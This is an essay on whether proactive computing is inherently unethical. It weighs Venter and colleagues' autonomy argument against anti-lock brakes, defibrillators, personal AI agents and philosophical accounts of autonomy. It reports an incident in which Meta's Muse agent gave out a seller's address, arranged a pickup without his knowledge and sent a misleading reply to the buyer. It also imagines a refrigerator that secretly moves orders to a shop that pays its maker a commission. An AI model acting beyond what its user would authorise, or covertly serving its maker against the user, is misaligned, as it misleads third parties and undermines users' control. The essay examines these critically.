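# Is proactive computing inherently unethical because it takes people out of the control loop?

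## What proactive computing is and where it leaves people

In proactive computing, machines sense what is going on around them, decide what to do and act without waiting for a command. A simple example is a thermostat that turns on the boiler before the family wakes. A more ambitious one is a software assistant that reads its owner's email overnight and finds a bill that has gone up. The computer scientist David Tennenhouse named the idea in 2000 and contrasted it with interactive computing, in which a person types, clicks or speaks and the machine responds. One objection to proactive systems is that they are unethical in principle because they act on people without asking. The strength of this objection depends a good deal on what the systems do and what role they leave for people.

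### Tennenhouse's proposal

Interactive computing was the older idea, and by 2000 it was very successful. It goes back to J.C.R. Licklider, who around 1960 imagined people and computers working in a close partnership he called symbiosis. The personal computer descends from that idea. It responds when somebody presses a key and does very little until the next key press.

Tennenhouse (2000), in *Proactive Computing*, argued that researchers had worked on this vision for forty years and could now declare victory, at least in the office. He expected the industry to ship about 150 million interactive machines (laptops, desktops and servers) that year, roughly 2% of the more than eight billion processors of all kinds. Another 12% were going into vehicles, 6% into robots, and nearly all the rest into other objects and fixed infrastructure. Most of these devices would interact with their surroundings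 and never directly with a person, and he thought computer science had largely ignored them.

His research agenda had three parts, each with a slogan:

- "Getting physical" meant tying computers to the world through sensors, which measure it, and actuators, the valves, motors and switches that change it.
- "Getting real" (as in real time) meant responding faster than a person could. Raw speed was the easier half of this. The harder half was feedback, since the actuators alter the very thing that the sensors are measuring.
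- "Getting out" meant that people would leave the operating loop.

The third part is the one that raises ethical problems, and Tennenhouse gave two reasons for taking that step. The first was speed. If a system has to respond within a few thousandths of a second, waiting for a person to approve each response makes it late. The second was number. He expected networked computers to outnumber people by a hundred or a thousand to one, and software agents to run to millions per user, which is too many for anyone to supervise individually. Sometimes only one of these reasons applies. Each of a hundred sensors in a house may be slow enough for a person to manage, but a person can't manage all hundred.

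Where people go once they are "out" of the loop is less clear than the slogan suggests. Tennenhouse described a move from human-centred to "human-supervised (or even unsupervised)" computing. Most of his article places people "above" the loop, where they supervise and make policy. The phrase "or even unsupervised" also allows for systems that nobody supervises, but he hardly returned to that possibility.

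Three years later, Want, Pering and Tennenhouse, of Intel's research arm, were more definite in *Comparing autonomic and proactive computing* (2003). They made human supervision the overarching theme of the field and distinguished it from both direct human control and complete automation. They argued that computers had multiplied while human attention had not. Many people once shared one computer, then each person had one, and by 2003 a typical American owned dozens, all competing for attention. They concluded that designers should remove people from the control loop wherever possible and call on them only for critical decisions. The reason they gave for stopping short of full automation was practical, not moral. They thought pure artificial intelligence could do the job but did not expect to have it soon, a reason that is much weaker in 2026.

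### One control loop, step by step

A control loop is a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and sensing the result. Tennenhouse's example of a faster-than-human system already in wide use was the anti-lock brake, which has a simple control loop. Suppose a driver on a wet road stamps on the brake pedal.

1. A sensor at each wheel measures how fast the wheel is turning.
2. A controller compares these readings with one another and with limits that engineers have set. One wheel is slowing much more sharply than the car could be, which means that it is about to lock and skid.
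3. The controller opens a valve and releases some of the brake pressure on that wheel.
4. The wheel picks up speed again, the sensor registers the change, and the controller lets the pressure rise.

The cycle repeats many times a second until the car stops or the driver lifts off.

Before this device existed, drivers learned to do the same job with the brake pedal. When they felt a skid begin, they eased off and pressed again, perhaps a couple of times a second if they stayed calm. These drivers were in the control loop because they decided each action.

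With anti-lock brakes, people are *above* the loop. The driver still decides when to brake, how hard, and when to stop, and a warning lamp lights if the system fails. But no person decides on any single release of brake pressure. The releases follow a policy that engineers wrote years earlier in another place. The driver cannot normally change that policy and may not know it exists. Being above the loop can therefore be a fairly limited role, shared among people who never meet, and whether it still amounts to control is a separate question.

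People are out of the loop only when nobody is doing either job. A braking system would come close if it revised its own limits from road data, with no engineer reviewing the changes and no lamp or pedal through which the driver could notice or intervene. Ordinary anti-lock brakes don't work this way. In everyday speech "out of the loop" covers both cases, as did Tennenhouse's slogan, so people can easily object to the supervised system for reasons that apply only to the unsupervised one.

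The word "autonomy" causes similar confusion. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without human input, and one of Tennenhouse's diagrams has an axis running from manual to autonomous. Philosophers use "autonomy" to mean a person's capacity and right to govern their own life. It is safer to call the engineers' property "machine independence" and keep "personal autonomy" for people, because more of one does not automatically mean less of the other. Programmed heating is more independent than a stove fed by hand, but a family that uses it does not seem to govern their lives any less. A phone tracker that one partner secretly checks by hand has almost no independence, yet it can seriously damage the other partner's autonomy.

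### What present systems do unasked

Want and colleagues also used home heating as their worked example, and it is still among the milder forms of proactive computing. The system follows set temperatures for morning, day, evening and night. It runs unnoticed, and anyone who feels cold can override it. They imagined a more anticipatory version that would use sensors around the house and the family calendar to adjust the heat for late workdays and holidays. They admitted that the example does not generalize well, since most decisions are more complicated than a choice between too hot and too cold.

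Automatic emergency braking goes further than anti-lock brakes, which modify braking the driver has already started. It starts braking on its own when a camera or radar detects a collision coming and the driver has not reacted. It cannot wait for the driver's approval, because the delay would use up the time in which braking helps.

The personal AI agents of 2026, by contrast, are assistants built on language models that work through a person's email, calendar, shopping accounts and other apps. OpenAI launched its version, called Dots, in September. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they are now available worldwide on its Plus, Pro and Business plans and are switched on by default for large organisations. A dot can notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It can also find that a recently bought television now costs $300 less,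 check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, begin a refund request.

OpenAI's dots do less without a prompt than the advertising might suggest. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (2026), citing OpenAI's help pages, reports that during what the company calls proactive research, a dot may read the sources its user has connected and save private notes. The research tools cannot directly message anyone, change content through plugins or operate a browser or computer, and the user's settings cannot loosen those limits. A second set of rules covers anything the dot then does with its findings. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (2026) describes these as built-in rules on when to act independently and when to ask, to which users can add their own. Every purchase needs the user's approval.

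Meta's rival agent, Muse, divides tasks in much the same way. It asks before it sends an email or buys something, but Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* (2026) reported that it can carry out "low-risk" tasks without sign-off. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) adds that purchases need approval every time, but for other tasks a user can let Muse take steps without asking each time, and can choose how long that permission lasts. This is prior consent, in which the user agrees in advance to a kind of action instead of approving each action separately.

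Anthropic's Claude Duet, still in a limited preview in the United States, needs fresh approval for each payment and is barred from some actions even with the user's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). It may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or get into another person's account.

So the same person can be in the loop for one of an agent's actions and above it for the next. For example, a user who approves a payment makes that decision themselves, but if they told Muse last week that it could answer messages, they are supervising its replies only if they look at them.

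Speed explains very little of this, since a refund request can wait a few hours. The agents are meant to save attention, the resource that Want and colleagues worried about in 2003, but the companies have found that asking permission uses it up. An agent that asked about everything would be interactive rather than proactive. Anthropic calls the problem "approval fatigue", and Help Net Security quotes its worry that people who get too many requests learn to tap through them. OpenAI presents it as an improvement that dots are now less likely to ask again for a permission the user has already given.

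### The user and everyone else

All these approvals go to the user. But a proactive system also acts on people who did not buy it, switch it on or choose its settings. An affected person is anyone the system acts on, including its user. With home heating, the affected people are mostly the users, plus an occasional guest. With emergency braking, they also include the passenger, who is thrown forward along with the driver, and the driver behind, who has to stop.

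In late September 2026, an AI agent made arrangements that its user said he learned of only afterwards. Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, had listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for 15 Canadian dollars and was using Meta's Muse to handle the replies. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) draws on screenshots Robb posted and reports that Muse negotiated a price, gave out his address and arranged a pickup. *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* (NDTV Profit, 2026) uses the same screenshots to reconstruct the evening of the pickup. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 he got an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", though Robb was not available. He gave up at 9:38 and left a negative rating.

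What went wrong is not entirely settled. David Singleton, a Meta executive, said the company would investigate, and that in earlier similar cases it had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked permission correctly. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports Robb's explanation that a standing permission for Marketplace messages let Muse make the arrangement, and that he had expected it to ask again before any visit. If he is right, Muse may have stayed within the permission as written and still done something he would have refused.

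That is a legitimate complaint, but it is the user's. Robb had chosen Muse and given it a permission, and afterwards he could tell it never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. The buyer had done neither and had no setting to change. Another approval request would probably have saved the buyer the trip, but it would have gone to Robb. Meta does mention people who do not use Muse in its British announcement, where it promises not to link information about them to any Meta account. This protects their data but gives them no say in how Muse's actions affect them. Duet's ban on entering other people's accounts comes closer to protecting the people affected, because the user cannot waive it, though it too applies without consulting anyone.

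Tennenhouse's article names delegation, safety and accountability among the issues that arise once computers have authority to decide things for people, but leaves them outside its scope. The systems that have since arrived vary a great deal in how fast they must act, how easily someone can override them and whether the people they act on ever consented, but they all act without waiting to be told. Does that make all of them inherently wrong, the anti-lock brake along with the pickup that its seller knew nothing about, or is something wrong only with some of them?

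## The argument that acting without asking is always wrong

*Interactive to proactive*, an extended abstract by Venter, Olivier and Britz for the computer-ethics conference ETHICOMP (2005), argues that proactive computing "seems to be inherently unethical". It takes four principles that doctors use to judge how they treat patients and applies them to machines that act without being asked. It concludes that such machines cannot satisfy one of the four, respect for autonomy.

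### Four principles from the clinic

Venter and colleagues described Tennenhouse's networks as running without human supervision, though in most of his own article people keep a supervising role. Because a proactive system changes its user's surroundings, it can help or hurt that person directly. Its promoters usually defend it by saying it will improve people's wellbeing, which is also the purpose of medicine. Like patients, its users are vulnerable to the thing they hope will benefit them.

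Venter and colleagues did not think a shared purpose was enough. An Aristotelian ethics based on purposes would also have to find virtues in the equipment. They saw some merit even in that odd idea, but they carried over the clinical principles mainly because of the parallels in benefit, harm and vulnerability.

The principles come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Venter and colleagues reworded them for computers:

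- Autonomy is the right of the user to decide what should happen in a given situation.
- Beneficence is the expectation that people will use the computer to do good.
- Non-maleficence is the expectation that nobody will use it with bad intent.
- Justice is the expectation that its use will be fair.

Careful designers and well-meaning owners can meet the last three, and Venter and colleagues could imagine proactive systems that did. But they thought autonomy was "not possible" for the user of a system that runs without human supervision.

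The abstract compresses the resulting argument into one sentence. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Respect for personal autonomy is necessary. A system that lacks it is unethical, whatever else is good about it.
2. Autonomy is the user's right to decide what should happen in a given situation.
3. A proactive system settles what happens in a given situation without the user, often faster than any person could.
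4. So no proactive system respects its user's autonomy.
5. So every proactive system is unethical.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three statements.

The word "inherently" makes the claim much stronger. If a heating system leaks data about when the family is away, that is a serious fault, but engineers can repair it and the system will still be proactive. An inherent fault would be present in every proactive system, however well designed. Even an agent that never makes a mistake and always does exactly what its owner would have chosen is unethical on this argument, because it acts without the owner's decision. This also makes the claim fairly easy to test, since one ethically acceptable proactive system would refute it.

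Two years later, Goujon, Darquennes and colleagues made a milder version of the argument in *Ethical, legal and social issues* (2007), which advised a European project on software that analyses people's faces and movements. They adopted the same definition of autonomy and held that a proactive system "by its very essence" limits the user's full autonomy. Such a limit can be small or worth accepting, so their version gives a reason to examine every proactive system closely, but not to condemn them all.

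### A limit taken from Lyotard

Venter and colleagues went beyond the dilemma and returned to the requirement of autonomy. They drew on the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who had asked what would follow if the inhuman came to inhabit what is "proper" to humankind. They concluded that proactive computing is acceptable only while it stays out of what is proper to humankind, but admitted that this boundary is fuzzy and hard to characterise in practice.

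Whether they can say this and still call autonomy necessary depends on what "necessary" means. They explain that the absence of any one principle "may lead to abuses", which is much weaker than the first premise above. Leaving a medicine cabinet unlocked may lead to abuses too, but that doesn't make it wrong. If autonomy is necessary only in this weak sense, it follows only that proactive computing is open to abuse and needs safeguards. To conclude that it is inherently unethical, they need the strict sense, in which nothing that lacks autonomy is acceptable. But then respecting Lyotard's boundary isn't enough to make a system acceptable. An anti-lock brake stays well away from whatever is distinctively human, yet it would still be unacceptable because it releases the pressure without consulting the driver.

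They could restore consistency by narrowing the second premise so that autonomy covers only decisions that are proper to humankind, such as whom to marry or what to believe, and not the pressure in a brake line. Autonomy could then be strictly necessary, and the brake could still respect it. Their phrase "revisiting the requirement" suggests that they had something like this in mind. But they would have to give up the original conclusion, because whether a system is unethical would depend on which decisions people hand to it, and designers can change that. The narrower premise is also hard to reconcile with their statement, near the end of the abstract, that users of proactive systems cannot have autonomy at all.

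Brain implants show both why the boundary is attractive and why it is fuzzy. In deep brain stimulation, electrodes in the brain deliver small pulses, most often to treat movement disorders. An adaptive or "closed-loop" version measures brain activity and adjusts the pulses itself. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* reports that 57% of the interviewed researchers, who work on such devices, raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One of them expected patients to mind more when the device treats mood, suggesting that a patient can regard a tremor as a mere dysfunction, whereas mood is closer to a person's "core sense of being".

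*Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* takes this further with a hypothetical woman whose implant treats depression. At a close friend's funeral, the device registers her grief as a worsening of her illness and counteracts it, and she realises that she isn't really sad. If anything is proper to humankind, mourning a friend is a good candidate, and stopping a tremor is not. Sleep, appetite and irritability fall somewhere in between. So Lyotard's question does seem to raise a real concern. But the implants for tremor and mood both act without asking, so this concern is about what they act on, which is a separate objection from the one in the numbered argument.

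At the end of the abstract, Venter and colleagues argued that clinical principles, though imperfect, work because the community has built professional bodies, review boards and government agencies around them, and because practitioners have adopted them as their own. (They had only anecdotal evidence for the last point.) They found neither the institutions nor this commitment in computing, and they saw some resistance to building them. This may have been the most useful point in the abstract, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "inherently". A review board separates good treatments from bad ones, which would be pointless if every instance of a practice were wrong. Anyone who wants such boards for proactive computing presumably expects them to approve some of it.

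### How binding the principles are in medicine

Beauchamp and Childress did not give autonomy the strict standing that the argument needs. As Goujon and colleagues explain, the four principles are *prima facie* duties. Each one binds unless a weightier duty outweighs it in the case at hand, and none of them ranks above the others in general. The third edition of the textbook set conditions for infringing one principle for the sake of another:

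- The moral aim must be realistic.
- No morally preferable alternative would honour both duties.
- The infringement must be the smallest that will do.
- Whoever infringes must try to limit the effects.

The fourth edition added that the reasons for the overriding principle must be better than the reasons for the one that gives way.

These conditions separate cases that the numbered argument treats alike. With automatic emergency braking, preventing a crash is a realistic aim, and there is no time to ask the driver first. The intervention is short, and the driver regains control when it ends. The Toronto pickup arranged by Meta's Muse looks much worse, since little depended on speed and the agent had the morally preferable alternative of asking Matt Robb first.

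Goujon and colleagues report critics' complaint that the principles are too general and offer no clear way to settle conflicts between them. The complaint is fair, since a company could probably persuade itself that convenience outweighs autonomy whenever it liked. But it doesn't support the numbered argument, which needs autonomy to rank first in every case. Venter and colleagues might answer that computing should use a stricter version of the principles than medicine does, because computing has no review boards to check how the principles are weighed. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it would no longer apply if such boards were set up.

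Some accepted medical practices also involve acting without asking. Surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim if delay would threaten the patient's life and they know of no refusal. One explanation is that the duty to help temporarily outweighs autonomy. Another is that autonomy does not apply, because the patient cannot exercise it. The Barcelona Declaration, a European statement of bioethical principles that Goujon and colleagues reproduce, takes the second view and lists coma patients among those who "cannot be considered having autonomy". On either explanation, the surgeons do nothing wrong by operating.

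However, this permission lasts only while the patient cannot answer, and it does not override a refusal that the doctors know about. A driver half a second from a collision is in a similar position because, though awake, they cannot answer in time. But the owner of an agent that works overnight is only asleep and can answer in the morning. The justification depends on having no time to ask, so it does not extend to systems that exist to save people's attention.

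Proactive computing can borrow the idea of advance consent from medicine. In an advance directive, people write down which treatments they would accept or refuse if they later became unable to decide. But they have to foresee the situation, and somebody has to raise the subject. According to *Ten Questions and Some Reflections about Palliative Care*, doctors rarely offer heart-failure patients and their families the discussions in which they would draw one up.

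### The implantable defibrillator

The implantable cardioverter defibrillator, or ICD, illustrates all these points. It protects people at risk of ventricular fibrillation, in which the lower chambers of the heart quiver instead of pumping. The person loses consciousness within seconds and dies within minutes unless something restores the rhythm. The device contains a battery and a computer, and a lead runs from it to the heart or nearby.

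Boersma, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, reported on a recent model whose lead lies under the breastbone, outside the blood vessels. On its standard settings, the control loop works like this:

1. Electrodes on the lead pick up the heart's electrical signal, and the device measures the time between beats.
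2. It counts a beat as dangerously fast if no more than 320 milliseconds have passed since the one before. That corresponds to about 188 beats a minute.
3. If 30 of the last 40 beats are that fast, it treats the rhythm as fibrillation. At exactly 188 beats a minute, 30 beats take a little under ten seconds, so a short flutter does not set it off.
4. It delivers a shock strong enough to stop the chaotic activity and let a normal rhythm return.
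5. It goes back to sensing. If the dangerous rhythm continues, it can shock again.

Doctors can also switch on a gentler response to some fast rhythms, a burst of small pacing pulses that often ends the episode without a shock. They adjust the settings to the patient's needs and history. Doctor and patient are therefore above the loop, because they set the device's policy in a consulting room.

Patients agree to this before the operation. According to *The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*, a European consensus document recommends that, as part of informed consent at implantation, doctors also discuss the option of switching the device off if the patient's health declines.

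The numbered argument's definition of autonomy implies that an ICD violates its owner's autonomy when it saves their life, because someone in fibrillation is not deciding what should happen. Few patients or cardiologists would describe it that way. If the ICD is ethically acceptable, then either autonomy is not strictly necessary or it does not require a fresh decision in each situation. Whether the ICD is acceptable depends partly on how well it works and how people live with it.

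#### When it shocks by mistake

Boersma and colleagues had device data from 706 patients over an average of about 13 months. Shocks ended all 61 of the dangerous episodes they were meant to treat, 57 of them at the first attempt. But 48 patients also received shocks they did not need, in 74 episodes. A patient's estimated chance of a first mistaken shock within a year was 7.1%, about the same as the 5.9% chance of a first needed one. In 30 of the mistaken episodes, the device had picked up electrical signals from outside the heart. In 23 it had counted signals from the upper chambers as extra beats, and in 19 it had reacted to a fast rhythm that began above the lower chambers.

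Medtronic makes the device, runs the registry and employs several of Boersma's co-authors, though an independent committee judged whether each treatment was appropriate. *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up* found mistaken shocks in 9.8% of patients at one year and 17.5% at three in the trial before the device went on sale. Medtronic then added software to stop the device from counting signals from the heart's upper chambers as beats. More established designs also give mistaken shocks. In the PRAETORIAN trial, which compared two of them, the rates were about 10% at one year and 15% at five, according to *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*.

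Those numbers are substantial. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* describes the psychological harm of a mistaken shock as significant. Older studies also linked such shocks to a higher risk of death, although a newer analysis of five trials found that link only for a first needed shock. Still, the errors don't show that the device is inherently wrong, because engineers can reduce them. The lower rate in the registry suggests that they have, even if the two groups of patients are not strictly comparable. Nobody asked the patient before the 61 episodes that the device treated correctly, either. If acting without asking were what made a shock wrong, those shocks would be just as bad as the mistaken ones. When patients consent to the device, they have to weigh the chance of pain and fright against the chance of sudden death.

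#### When the patient is dying

The field's definition of an "appropriate" shock hides a different problem because it leaves out the patient's wishes. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* classes a shock as "appropriate" if it responds to a dangerous rhythm that meets the criteria in the device's programming. Someone in the last days of cancer may go into fibrillation and receive a shock that meets this definition but that they would have badly wanted to avoid.

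Patients can have the shocks switched off. *The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* distinguishes this from euthanasia and assisted suicide, because the underlying disease causes the death and switching off the device introduces no new harm. But *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* reports a Dutch study of people who had died with an ICD, which found that only 35% had discussed deactivation, 42% had their device deactivated and 9% had shocks in their last month. In *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure*, Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2020) reviewed the records of 51 patients who died of worsening heart failure at a Tokyo hospital and found that 12 had deactivated the therapy.

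Part of the reason is that the conversation is hard to start. Patients, families and staff have come to associate the device with survival and protection, according to *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit*, so turning it off can feel like giving up. The objection to acting without asking has force here, but it applies to the people around the patient, who had weeks or months to ask, rather than to the device, which had about ten seconds.

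#### How patients feel about it

In interviews, patients with heart implants describe both reassurance and anxiety. *The Life Experience of Patients*, which brings together qualitative studies, includes one in which 15 Swedes with an implanted defibrillator described security, gratitude and faith in the future. In another, 21 Dutch patients in their first year with the device described dependency and uncertainty about when a shock might come. *The Information Needs and Experiences of People* found similar anxieties in Reddit posts by people with implants, who also wrote about learning to trust the device.

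*Health Literacy in the Context of Implant Care* compared people who received a heart implant after an emergency with people who had known about their condition beforehand. Those who had known were able to prepare and felt more secure. One said he had "wanted to have it and also got it". An emergency patient, who said he had been dead for about two minutes, didn't really feel safe. Nearly dying would frighten most people whether or not they had chosen the implant, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of choosing. Still, it fits the idea that patients care more about having chosen the device than about being asked each time it acts.

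### How far consent in advance can stretch

A defender of the numbered argument could reply that the ICD patient did decide what should happen, only earlier, so the device respects the patient's autonomy. The argument would still apply to systems that act on people who never agreed to them. This reply is probably right, but a defender who makes it can no longer define autonomy as deciding in the given situation. They must also give up the word "inherently", because whether the same device is wrong now depends on whether the patient agreed to it.

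*Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* discusses how a court might one day impose a brain implant on a convicted offender, or offer it as an alternative to prison. The implant could be identical to one that a patient asks a doctor for. But the offender would not have consented to an imposed implant, and might accept an offered one only out of desperation to avoid more time in prison. The objection is to how the person came to have the implant, so redesigning its control loop would not answer it.

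Consenting in advance also changes what a person is responsible for. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* quotes a description of proposed epilepsy devices that would detect an approaching seizure and treat it without the patient needing "to consent to each occurrence". Other devices would only warn the patient, who could then stop what she was doing or take medicine. The warning keeps her in the loop and tells her more about her own condition, but it also leaves her to act on it. *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* cites the neuroethicist Philipp Kellmeyer and colleagues, who argue that a patient with the automatic device is responsible for agreeing to it but not for any particular seizure. A patient who ignores a warning may be to blame for what follows. Being asked every time is therefore a burden as well as a right, and some people may reasonably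 prefer not to be asked.

Some people with diabetes have made that choice for themselves by connecting a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a phone app, which calculates and delivers the doses. In *I spend more time on the ecosystem than on the disease*, Jesper, a user, reports that he now spends much less time on his diabetes than he used to, though as the title suggests, looking after the equipment takes time too. But these users program the app themselves from open-source code, so they know the policy they have agreed to unusually well.

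Consent becomes harder to interpret when the policy can change on its own. A patient who accepts shocks at 188 beats a minute has accepted something definite. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* notes that AI-based heart devices, unlike those with fixed rules, can update their thresholds over time. If such a device moved its threshold to 175 in its third year, the consent form from the first year would barely cover the new shocks. The same paper calls for records of when and why the device acted and a way for clinicians to override it, and it describes regulators moving from one-time approval to supervision over a product's whole life. Venter and colleagues found institutions of this kind lacking in computing. They can keep a changing device close to what the patient agreed to, though someone may still need to ask the patient again.

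None of these medical cases involves a stranger. The defibrillator shocks the person who agreed to carry it, and the pump doses the person who programmed it. These cases help show what a user can authorise in advance, but they are little help with what anyone owes the buyer who stood outside Robb's building. The checklist that Goujon and colleagues take from Beauchamp and Childress includes the question of whether "all relevant parties" consent, but Venter and colleagues gave the right to decide to "the user". Venter and colleagues' definition is therefore too strict about users, who can decide ahead of time, and it leaves out everyone else affected.

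## What personal autonomy requires

A usable definition of autonomy has to require more than just any earlier agreement, but less than a fresh decision every time a device acts. Patients with implanted defibrillators decide in advance, and they are still autonomous. If any earlier agreement were enough, though, someone who tapped "accept" under forty pages of terms would count as governing her own life.

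Philosophers have defined autonomy in many ways. In *Threats to Autonomy from Emerging ICTs*, Dainow (2017) examined technologies from brain implants to robots and found that whether one of them threatens autonomy usually depends on which definition the critic has in mind. The word was first used in politics, for states that made their own laws instead of receiving them from an imperial court. In 1785 Immanuel Kant applied the idea to individuals, to argue that ordinary people can work out what is right without a superior to tell them. Later philosophers extended it to the running of one's own life. They disagree about whether a person must control each act, the motives behind it, the life it belongs to, or her dealings with the people and things that influence her.

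A refrigerator that does the shopping, a stock example in this literature, can test all four. Suppose Nadia buys one and switches on automatic restocking. In spring it reorders milk whenever the carton is nearly empty. In summer, after a software update, it replaces butter and whole milk with low-fat versions and stops buying puddings, because her household eats more saturated fat than health guidelines advise. In autumn it moves her orders to a shop that charges slightly more and pays the refrigerator's maker a commission, which nobody tells her about.

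### Choosing each act

On the strictest conception, Nadia is autonomous about a matter only if she decides it herself when it comes up. The numbered argument relies on this conception, which is attractive because it leaves no room for anyone to claim they already know what she would have wanted.

On this conception, the milk, the diet and the change of shop are also wrong for the same reason, since she chose none of them when the orders went out. Most people would think the milk and the commission are very different cases, so a conception that doesn't distinguish them probably uses the wrong criterion.

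People do not make every choice deliberately in the rest of their lives either. They pay the rent by standing order and let a friend pick the film. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, pointed out that drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else. If autonomy required a deliberate choice each time, people would repeatedly fail to act autonomously on an ordinary drive to work.

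A defender could weaken the requirement to a standing power to decide. Nadia needn't approve every carton, as long as she can step in whenever she likes. This weaker requirement is much more plausible, but a proactive system can meet it, for instance by listing tomorrow's order and letting her remove items.

### Endorsing one's motives

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt shifted attention from acts to motives. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he observed that people have desires about their own desires. He imagined two drug addicts who have the same craving and both take the drug. One hates the craving and struggles against it, but fails to resist it. The other is glad of the craving and would want it back if it faded, so only he has the will he wants to have.

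In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to step back from one's preferences and either accept them or try to change them in light of deeper values. He adds that this reflection must be the person's own, which it isn't if somebody has deceived or manipulated her.

Strictly, neither account applies much to the milk, because ordering milk doesn't change Nadia's motives. Proactive systems mostly change the world around people, not their wills. To apply such accounts to machines, Dainow takes them to mean that a system preserves autonomy when the user would have agreed to its action if given the chance. The milk order easily passes this test. Whether the diet passes depends on which desires Nadia endorses. If she has been trying for years to give up puddings, the refrigerator supports the desire she endorses, like a friend who hides the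 reluctant addict's supply. If she loves butter and is at peace with that, the same delivery works against her. She would presumably have refused to pay extra at the new shop for nothing, though she might have agreed to it in return for a cheaper refrigerator.

But the fact that someone would have agreed is a weak substitute for their agreement. A neighbour who borrows a car without asking has done something wrong even if the owner would have lent it. What Nadia would have said is also a guess, and here the guess comes from the maker's software.

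Asking Nadia afterwards doesn't settle it either. Dainow points out that a patient's later approval of a brain implant may simply be a result of what the implant did to her. A refrigerator can have a similar effect more slowly. After six months of low-fat milk, Nadia may find whole milk unpleasantly rich and say she is glad of the change. Dworkin's condition excludes approval that rests on deception or manipulation, but a gradual change of taste is not obviously either.

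### Governing a life

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others.

Two of his imaginary cases explain the second condition. In one, a man who has fallen into a pit has enough food, but he can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. In the other, a woman shares a small island with a wild animal that never stops hunting her, so every choice she makes is about surviving the next hour. Neither has an autonomous life, because his choices are all trivial and hers are all desperate. The man makes all his own decisions, so his case also shows that doing so isn't enough for autonomy.

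By this standard the spring milk order is harmless and might even help, since it gives Nadia a little more time for things she cares about. The diet matters more to some people than to others. Low-fat butter changes very little for someone who eats whatever is there, but food can also be part of a religion, a marriage or a career. A cook who finds the wrong ingredients in her kitchen has lost some control over work that is central to her life.

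Because Raz judges autonomy over a whole life, it is hard to object to any small loss of control on his view. No single order from the refrigerator, suggestion from her phone, or meeting that an assistant accepts on her behalf will stop Nadia being the author of her life. Added together, though, they could leave her with a life that she merely approves of. On Raz's view, we can recognise that loss once it has happened, but there is no obvious point at which she should have objected.

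Raz's third condition better explains what is wrong with the secret commission. The money may come to a few pence an order, which changes nothing important in Nadia's life. But Raz thought manipulation was objectionable because it subjects one person to another's will, regardless of how much the manipulated person loses. Keeping the commission secret comes close to manipulation, because it prevents Nadia from making a decision she would otherwise have made.

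### Freedom among other people and things

Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that people learn their values from others and need others to keep living by them, whereas the discussion so far has treated outside influence mainly as a threat. In Dainow's example, a robot that replaces a nurse may do every task correctly and still reduce a patient's autonomy, if human contact helped sustain that autonomy. The same objection can apply even to the milk delivery. If Nadia's elderly father lives with her, and fetching the milk gave him his only daily conversation with anyone outside the house, the delivery has taken that conversation from him. The objection depends on his circumstances, not on the order having been placed without anyone asking for it.

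The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2009), in *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology*, extended this kind of thinking to objects. Speed bumps slow drivers down, and wide roads tempt them to go faster, so technology already influences even a driver with no gadgets. Verbeek concluded that freedom cannot be the absence of such influence. Following Michel Foucault, he understood it as people's ability to work out a relationship to whatever influences them.

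Verbeek's main example is a trial in the Dutch city of Tilburg, where a system held cars to the local speed limit. The drivers could not choose to speed, but Verbeek says the system won a lot of praise. People developed a calmer way of driving that they enjoyed, and most of those involved came to find the restriction comfortable. He thought they had given up some supposed autonomy and gained a form of freedom in return.

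For Verbeek, an unrequested action is compatible with freedom if the person can see how the device is steering her and decide what place to give it in her life. The milk meets this standard, and so does the diet, provided the refrigerator displays what it has changed and why, since Nadia can then try the new food for a while and decide whether to keep it. The autumn change fails because she cannot take any attitude to a commission she has never heard of. The standard is also hard to meet for much proactive computing, which people buy so that they don't have to notice it.

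An obvious objection is that Verbeek is too forgiving. Prisoners also work out a relationship to their confinement, and some become calmer. The Tilburg drivers' contentment is good evidence that they found the system pleasant to live with, but people can be content with restrictions that nobody had any right to impose. Verbeek called disputes over whether behaviour-influencing technology is desirable at all a "rearguard action". He seems right about technology in general but wrong about particular devices, which people can sensibly refuse. He did want a public debate about what kind of life such devices should serve, and that debate could lead people to refuse some of them.

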